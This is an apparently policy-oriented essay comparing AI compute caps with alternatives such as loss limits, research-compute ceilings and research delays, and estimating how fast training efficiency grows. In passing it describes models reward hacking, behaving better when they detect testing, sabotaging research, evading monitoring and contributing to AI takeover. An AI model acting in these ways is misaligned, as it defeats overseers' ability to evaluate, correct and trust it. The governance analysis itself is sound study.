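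Training methods will also change. If governments set a cap of 10^26 FLOP today, a run at the cap in two years will have an effective compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP if training efficiency triples each year, or 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP if it grows sixfold each year, and nobody has experience with models at either level.

Safe use so far is therefore a good argument for letting people keep the models they have, but a much weaker one for letting companies train new models with the same compute, which a cap at the frontier permits. Aguirre himself warns against developing systems first and deciding afterwards whether they are unsafe, since a system in wide use is very hard to withdraw.

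### How a speed limit changes the margin

Aguirre's speed limit partly answers this objection, because a model is more dangerous when it runs on more computing power. Under a speed limit, C_danger becomes the least training compute that yields a dangerous system *at the permitted speed*. That can't be lower than the figure without a speed limit, and it may be higher. Ruiloba Portilla found that a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 25 times as much inference to match the larger one. If that ratio held generally, a speed limit 25 times tighter would widen the margin roughly as much as a training cap ten times lower.

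The limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would do little to keep AI slow enough for people to supervise. Llama 3.1-405B takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so a single system at the limit could produce about 120 million tokens a second. That equals 2.5 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read. Effective supervision would require a much lower limit or a separate limit on each copy.

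The exchange rate also refers to the total inference spent on a task, which a speed limit only spreads over a longer time. A job of 10^24 operations takes less than three hours at the limit and twelve days at a hundredth of it. The delay would help someone trying to detect and stop a cyberattack, but it would barely hinder someone who wants a weapon design and can wait two weeks.

An operator could also divide one system into many slower ones. If the task splits into parts, a hundred groups of copies, each running at a hundredth of the limit, can do as much work as one system running at the limit. Aguirre's rules nominally cover this, since they add up all the computation that contributed to an output. But the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a few employees could keep the groups legally separate by editing results before passing them on. Hardware locks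 would help little. They can restrict the very fast connections between thousands of chips needed to train a large model, but copies of a finished model can run on separate servers and exchange text over an ordinary network.

### Lowering the cap over time

The other way to deal with better methods is to lower the cap as they arrive. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date and propose that an expert panel revise it. The panel would follow a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The proposal also includes a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

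An agreement could instead fix the reductions in advance. If the cap falls by a factor of h each year while efficiency rises by a factor of g, then after t years

safety margin = starting margin × (h / g)^t

If the cap falls as fast as efficiency rises (h = g), the margin stays the same. Companies could then always train models about as good as the ones they have, even as the permitted compute shrank. If the cap falls threefold a year and efficiency rises sixfold, the margin halves each year. A starting margin of 10 would then last a little over three years, compared with fifteen months under a fixed cap.

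The table applies three possible schedules to Aguirre's cap, using his figure of 2.5 and the estimates of 3 and 6 for language models.

| Date | Cap falling 2.5-fold a year (FLOP) | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| March 2026 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| March 2027 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| March 2028 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
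| March 2030 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

After two years the highest cap is almost six times the lowest, and after five years it is about 80 times the lowest. A schedule that fell too slowly would let capability rise, and one that fell too fast would forbid models as good as those already in use. The rate of progress may also change. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. A panel would therefore still have to correct the schedule. But an automatic reduction has an advantage over a panel alone, because the cap keeps falling when the members disagree, and a country that profits from the present limit can't preserve it by stalling.

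A cap that started at 10^27 FLOP and was divided by three each year would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 in just over six years. If it was divided by six each year, it would get there in just under four. Inspectors would then have to find clusters of about a hundred chips, but they would have had those years to register the chips and learn how to look for such small clusters.

Lowering Aguirre's cap could also make existing models illegal to run. The cap applies to every output, so a model would become illegal once the cap fell below the compute used to train it. On the threefold schedule, this would happen to Llama 3.1-405B in early 2028. An agreement that promised users they could keep the models they have would need to exempt older models and limit how much further anyone could train them.

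## The case against relying on a compute cap

A fixed compute cap loses its safety margin as training methods improve, and setting a falling cap requires guessing how fast they will improve. Some people who want to slow AI development would therefore limit something else, such as how well a model predicts text or how much computing power a company uses for research. Others oppose binding limits altogether.

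### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November. He argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict an enormous body of text, so developers should track how good that prediction has become. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

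loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to a token before seeing it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI measures both on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to 2.1, so the newest model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

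Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit accounts for better pretraining algorithms. If a model reaches the limit after 10^26 FLOP and pretraining then becomes three times as efficient, the developer reaches the same loss with a third of the compute and has to stop there. The permitted compute falls as fast as efficiency rises, so no schedule or panel is needed to revise it. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was a much better basis for a limit than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and loss hasn't saturated, whereas many benchmarks have.

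Someone would still have to choose the number for a loss limit, and the dangerous level of loss is as unknown as C_danger. Companies test on different data and split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't comparable. Anthropic's figures fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but this doesn't show that it is ahead of OpenAI. A neutral body could make losses comparable with a shared test set, but deciding what loss is dangerous would be much harder. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks.

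### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied in the same essay that disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. A cap on loss set between those of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates from 19 models with downloadable weights that capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but he is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models.

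Developers could also easily make their pretraining loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Lowering a model's ECI score is harder, because the developer has to damage the product or lie about the results.

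Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach the model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Among models that entered post-training together, the larger ones misbehaved less in Anthropic's automated audits. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, while Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so its lower score may partly reflect caution during tests. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

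OpenAI worries more about the opposite danger, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less of it for people to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

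These objections apply only partly to a compute cap. If the cap includes post-training, it doesn't favour either pretraining or reinforcement learning, because an operation spent on either uses up the same allowance. Compute is also harder to misstate than loss, if inspectors can count the chips. But a cap that covered only pretraining would create the incentive Kaplan fears.

### The overhang

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it, supports a loss limit with reservations. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that a limit would help but that other measures would help more. To show how a company could game the limit, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could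 be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about whether a company had changed its training objective for a good reason. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

Their other main worry is an overhang, meaning unused progress that someone could quickly put to use. Under a loss limit, companies could keep inventing better pretraining algorithms without using them in a frontier model. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year and the limit lasts a year, the first company to resume could train a model with three to six times the effective compute on the same chips. Someone could also steal the algorithms in the meantime. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns about companies using the waiting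 time to find better training methods.

A compute cap leads to a different overhang. Companies can use new algorithms immediately in runs below the cap, so fewer accumulate unused, but they can't use their capacity for larger runs. A company limited to 10^26 FLOP but with enough chips for a run of 10^27 could increase its effective compute tenfold in its first run after the cap ended. A government leaving the agreement could do the same.

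Larsen and colleagues think an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the time gained. Suppose a limit stops progress for a year, and companies then catch up with the old trend within three months. Safety researchers get an extra year to study the old models, but only three months to study all the models that would otherwise have appeared over fifteen months. If the limit stays in place or governments lift it gradually, the burst of progress may never come.

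Nearly all proposals for slowing AI leave some overhang. Larsen and colleagues would reduce the overhang from a compute cap by also limiting research on pretraining algorithms, and MIRI includes such a limit in its treaty for the same reason. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that any slowdown is much more effective if it slows the research itself than if it only delays training runs.

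### A ceiling on research compute

The AI Futures Project's most developed alternative limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and another 2 per cent on customer queries that feed back into training. They propose a ceiling of 15 per cent, with the rest going to customers, safety research and monitoring. They roughly estimate that such a ceiling, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster) by a year.

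The ceiling on research covers experiments, synthetic data and the AI agents that do research inside the company, none of which are limited by a cap on run size. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a company could run a thousand experiments of 10^25 FLOP each and use what it learned to get more from every later run. In the formula for the safety margin, the cap sets the starting value, while the ceiling lowers g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If the ceiling lowered g from 6 to 3, a margin of 10 would last about two years instead of fifteen months.

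However, if the cap limits only the share of compute a company spends on research, research compute can still grow with the company's total. Going from 66 to 15 per cent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, but a company that doubled its total compute each year would be back at the original amount in a little over two years. To keep research compute down, the ceiling would have to keep falling. Larsen and Dean themselves think the measure most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra year to set up a more durable regime, such as MIRI's agreement.

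A ceiling on capabilities research also requires far more detailed verification than a cap does. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it and for how long, and classify each as capabilities work or something else. Research that improves both safety and capabilities would count towards the ceiling. The company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen (2026) admit on the proposal's website that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think better auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports spending 15 per cent on capabilities work could be spending 21 per cent.

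An earlier version avoids some of the classification. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving only 5 per cent for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it for capabilities work would be giving that work to its competitors.

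Companies can already produce figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its key measurements.

### A delay before models do research

Lifland and colleagues suggest an alternative to the compute shares. A company could train and sell a new model, but could not use it for AI research until some months after training had finished. Their best guess for the delay is nine months, so a model completed in January could not help build its successor until October.

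A compute cap doesn't address this danger, because it lets a developer run thousands of copies of any model trained within the cap to invent better algorithms. The delay makes each cycle of this research take at least nine months, however little compute the model needed. It also postpones the point at which models can sabotage research or shape the next model to suit their own goals. Kaplan's essay supports a much milder version of the delay that Amodei had recently suggested, a cooling-off period of some days in which evaluators could test a new internal model before the developer uses it for research.

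Auditors would have to make sure nobody inside the company used a restricted model for research. Staff could get around the rule by using the public version of their own model, or a competitor's model, and bringing the results back in. Lifland therefore thinks auditors would need to account for all of a company's compute and distinguish its own use from its customers'. The delay also creates an overhang, because a company that broke the rule would immediately have a much more capable research staff than its competitors.

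### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues would ideally have governments limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the law would set a maximum, for example 1 per cent a month.

Safety assessors could consider any source of risk, including small training runs, heavy reinforcement learning, poor security and careless use of models inside the company. A company could go faster if it had strong evidence of safety. Companies would also have a reason to agree on algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient. A compute cap discourages such algorithms because it limits how many operations a company can use.

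The risk is hard to estimate. A company with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month would have an 11 per cent chance of causing one within a year. Five such companies would together have a 45 per cent chance, if their risks were independent. A tolerable ceiling on monthly risk would have to be far lower, and assessors would have to distinguish between very small probabilities without any record of past catastrophes to calibrate their estimates. They would also need to know when a company was using AI to automate its research. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, which leaves the system open to an incompetent or malicious government.

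### Anthropic's 10^25 threshold

Sam McCandlish complains that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses capable models, though he is discussing the law rather than treaties. According to IT之家, he says that relying on this threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. He wants the threshold lowered to 10^25 FLOP, and he wants regulators to also consider a model's abilities and the pace of AI-assisted research.

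Anthropic has been lobbying for stricter rules since June, when it published a framework that would give the government authority to block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026). By October, a draft bill was circulating in Congress that treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. Models above that threshold would still be legal, and the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026).

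David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He worries that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Two days later, McCandlish's disclosure showed that some of them had been trained with less than a tenth of that estimate.

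Sacks is still right that cheap runs would exceed the lower threshold. By MIRI's estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about ten million dollars, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A law could exempt small companies by also setting a minimum developer size. The lower threshold will also become outdated, as the old one did.

### The case for no limit

Much of the case against any cap comes from arguments by Amodei and Sacks, though neither opposes all rules. Amodei wants a law with speed limits that would stop AI from improving itself without human control.

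The first argument against a cap is that people would lose some of the benefits of AI. Amodei became interested in AI because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. He expects it to speed up science and the reduction of poverty too, and to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. A cap would certainly give up some of these benefits to avoid a harm that may never come. How much would be lost depends on how far below the frontier the cap is set.

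Rivals may not comply with the cap. If democratic countries stop at 10^26 FLOP and an authoritarian government secretly trains a model with 10^27, the cap gives that government the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that even a purely American slowdown would slow China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. That would shrink a rival's advantage but wouldn't stop the rival from exceeding the cap. MIRI proposes making the cap international and inspecting the hardware, though its own researchers expect inspectors to miss at least 10,000 chips.

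Opponents can also argue that compute is too weakly related to harm. If the danger depends heavily on the developer's care, as Amodei believes, a careful company might train a safe model with 10^27 FLOP while a careless one trains a dangerous model with 10^25. The cap would stop the safe model and allow the dangerous one. In the inequality used earlier, the cap would give up V while hardly reducing Δp.

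Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this argument. backslashN points out that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own proposed international agreement, would have let researchers publish their algorithms. The plan assumed that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use those algorithms. That assumption may soon be false if training a frontier model takes much less than 10^26 FLOP. About 1,000 H100s running at full speed can perform 10^25 FLOP in four months, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that intelligence services could find a cluster of that size.

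### What defenders of a cap reply

A cap can be useful even if the link between compute and harm is imperfect. With any given set of methods, more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. The careful company training with 10^27 FLOP could be wrong about its own model. Defenders can also use the point about small clusters to argue for stricter controls. If 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a frontier model, that is a reason to set the cap lower, register more chips and restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

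Compute's main advantage is still that inspectors can check it before a run begins. A developer can forecast loss, but an inspector can confirm it only by testing the model, and a capability score requires a finished model. By then someone may have stolen the weights, or the company may have started using the model for research.

Most defenders don't rely on the cap alone either. MIRI combines it with limits on research and chip ownership, and Aguirre combines it with a speed limit, licensing and liability. The alternatives also require much of the same monitoring. Lifland notes that auditors can't enforce a research ceiling or a delay unless they know that no chips are hidden from them. The same is true of a rule requiring approval for training runs. But to enforce a cap on large runs, inspectors mainly need to know whether many chips have worked together on one model for weeks, while a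 research ceiling requires them to understand the purpose of every job.

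## How much more a fixed amount of training compute buys each year

How long a cap stays safe depends on g, the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. A cap at the frontier could stay safe for a few years if g is near 3, but only for months if g is 60. Researchers have published estimates across that whole range, partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things.

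### Measuring efficiency

To measure g, researchers fix a level of performance, such as a score on a set of tests, and compare how much training compute developers needed to reach it in successive years. If the first model to reach the score took 10^25 FLOP and a model released a year later took 2 × 10^24, efficiency rose fivefold. Better data and better algorithms both contribute to this, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead of the usual "algorithmic progress".

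The most direct way to measure the yearly gain is to take the models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them and fit a trend line to them. Few models qualify for each line, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. This is probably because OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI, but a line through the two models would show a fivefold gain in a month, or 244 million-fold in a year.

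The other method is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in December 2025 with

score = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. When b rises by Δb, the compute needed for the old score falls by a factor of

10^(Δb / k)

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the efficiency estimate a lot. Suppose better methods add 10 points a year. Efficiency then rises tenfold a year if ten times the compute is also worth 10 points, about sixfold if it is worth 13, and a hundredfold if it is worth 5. Aaron Scher of MIRI points out in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

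### Estimates from 3 to 60

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or 22,000 over the whole period. The estimate leaves out post-training, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length, so it is better evidence of past progress than of the current rate.

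Ho and colleagues' later estimate of 6 includes some gains from post-training. They got 20 from a different regression. When they drew lines directly through the record-setting models, they got values from 2 to 400, with a central value of 10.

Scher used the direct method. He combined scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks with Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025, and fitted a line for each of a dozen score levels. The median line showed a 16-fold gain a year, and the individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. An average using weights he chose himself was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He expected a 20-fold gain in the following year.

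A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 for the weighted average and an unchanged 16 for the median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections stand. Developers may have tuned recent models to the benchmarks, or test questions may have leaked into the training data. Recent models also reason for longer before answering, so they save training compute partly by using more inference compute. In Scher's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Even so, the commenter expected a thirteenfold gain on Scher's measure over the next year, far above 3.

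Other corrections could lower the estimate. In the 2024 study that gave the threefold figure, Epoch AI wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. A simple comparison also favours the lower estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain each year.

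The table gives the main estimates and how long a safety margin would last under each. A margin that starts at M and shrinks by a factor of g each year reaches 1 after log M / log g years.

| Yearly factor | Source | Range given | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Epoch AI, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
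| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 2 to 50 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20 | Scher, overall expectation | 2 to 200 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | – | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites the whole range from 3 to 60 without choosing a figure. The individual estimates have ranges just as wide. If g is 2, a tenfold margin lasts more than three years, but if g is 50, it lasts seven months. A government that wanted the margin to last two years even if g is 50 would have to start with a 2,500-fold margin.

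### Catching up with existing models and going beyond them

Scher distinguishes two rates that the table mixes together. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a developer surpass every existing model. Catch-up is probably faster, because developers can copy proven methods and train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation only helps a developer reach a level that a larger model has already reached.

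Which of the two rates applies depends on whether the cap is below today's frontier. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with today's models still in use, as MIRI proposes, developers could train on the outputs of models made with a hundred times as much compute, so the catch-up rate would apply until they reached today's frontier. At 20-fold a year, a compliant model could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP in about eighteen months, unless the limits on research prevented it. After that, developers would have no more capable model to learn from, and progress would slow to the frontier rate.

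If the cap is at the frontier and the danger lies beyond it, only the frontier rate counts from the start. The figure of 60 is then probably much too high, and it is the wrong measure to use in arguing against such a cap. But a single secret run above the cap could produce a teacher model and make the catch-up rate apply again. Aguirre's rule that a distilled model's compute total must include its teacher's would rule this out for companies that comply.

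### OpenAI's loss data

The newest evidence on the frontier rate is the series of pretraining losses that Pachocki published in November, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break that Cotra et al. place in February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

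This doesn't mean that g rose sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. A steady sevenfold acceleration would also be hard to believe. Over a short range, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a slope seven times as steep would mean it was growing ten-million-fold a year. A one-off jump is more plausible. The test sample is also all code, so heavier training on code could lower the loss without improving the model as much in general.

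In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation than an acceleration in research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements at once, and then used chips it already had for several larger runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline explanation.

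Capability scores show a much smaller change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024, when reasoning models were arriving. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist finds that progress roughly doubled in speed once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same shift to reasoning models, arriving later. But one of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* shows no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

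METR has since suggested that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, which could explain why loss and capability scores disagree, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most capability tests let it write a long answer. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

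For a cap, why the loss fell matters more than how fast it fell. A cap would have prevented OpenAI's gains if they came from larger runs, but not if they came from two years of accumulated research, which would have worked under a cap too. In that case, the safety margin would have held up for two years and then shrunk suddenly in the spring of 2026, a change that the average rate alone would not have shown.

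### Gains that need large runs

All these estimates assume that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same amount in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute, and those tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten in total. Adding estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far short of the historical figure of 22,000.

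They found most of the missing gain in changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word after another, to the transformer. For both designs, loss above a minimum level falls as a power of compute, but it falls faster for the transformer. If the loss is proportional to C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, the new design saves a factor of

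f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

When β is larger than α, f grows with C. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a poor level of loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the typical large run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold saving. The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text, which gave a further 3.7-fold saving. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the total 3,360-fold gain.

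So a cap might reduce g as well as C_cap. Part of the apparent yearly progress in methods would have come from using the same methods in ever larger runs, and this part would stop once runs could no longer grow. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that developers may overlook an innovation that looks unimpressive in small experiments.

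The evidence for this is limited at the scale of frontier models. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fourteen-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1-405B, and the headline figures depend on extrapolating by several orders of magnitude. The study also covers nothing after 2023 and doesn't test data or reinforcement learning.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is small when a company measures its progress from one year to the next. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, matching the result with the 2025 methods would take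 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. Companies under a cap would be in this second situation, so a tenfold margin would last two and a half years instead of just under two.

Gains from better data may also depend less on the size of the run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models, pairing each year's public training data with each year's published model design from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. Together, that is a 44-fold gain over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may help large models less, since large models have room to learn from poor text too, and that many new designs mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible.

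Recent experience is also evidence against a strong slowdown. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving through a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explain this more easily than gains from scale do. Kaplan's account of the Claude models supports the same conclusion. A cap at the frontier would probably lower g somewhat, but it would be unwise to rely on that when choosing the level of the cap.

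### How much compute it takes to find better methods

A cap could also slow progress by denying researchers the compute they need for experiments. An earlier paper by Barnett, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), tests this on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

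Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed only short tests. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if governments had limited each researcher to either eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The limits he tested are much stricter than a cap on training runs, since they apply to all the experiments behind an innovation.

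His method counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the gain. That difference doesn't support the argument for a slowdown, because even an innovation as valuable as the transformer took little compute to invent. The experiments in the original transformer paper took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about eleven hours on a single H100, and large runs were needed only to exploit the transformer fully.

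The study has gaps that could hide a larger need for compute. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and most of the later tests of whether an idea works in large models. He also had no data on the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would use it more carefully.

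The compute used to develop a typical innovation has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs significant compute will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A strict limit on experiments might then slow progress noticeably. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on single runs would not slow it noticeably, because researchers could test ideas at any size up to the cap and could not legally use a method that worked only above it.

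### The human brain as a comparison

At some point training must stop getting cheaper, and a high enough floor would let a cap stay safe for good. The human brain offers a rough idea of where the floor might be. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. It has somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about once a second on average. Thirty years are about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a person of thirty has used

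10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 operations

This total of about 10^24 FLOP equals MIRI's cap and is a hundredth of California's threshold. An H100 also performs about 10^15 operations a second, so on this estimate one chip running for thirty years does as much computation as a person by the age of thirty. If developers could make training as efficient as human learning, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a system that has the abilities of a capable adult and can be copied. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, training would reach that efficiency in about four years if efficiency tripled each year, and in about two and a half years if it grew sixfold each year.

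The estimate depends on several disputable premises. Nobody knows how many digital operations it takes to reproduce what a synapse does, and reasonable assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. The thirty-year total could therefore be anywhere from 10^22 operations, MIRI's lower threshold, to 10^26, California's.

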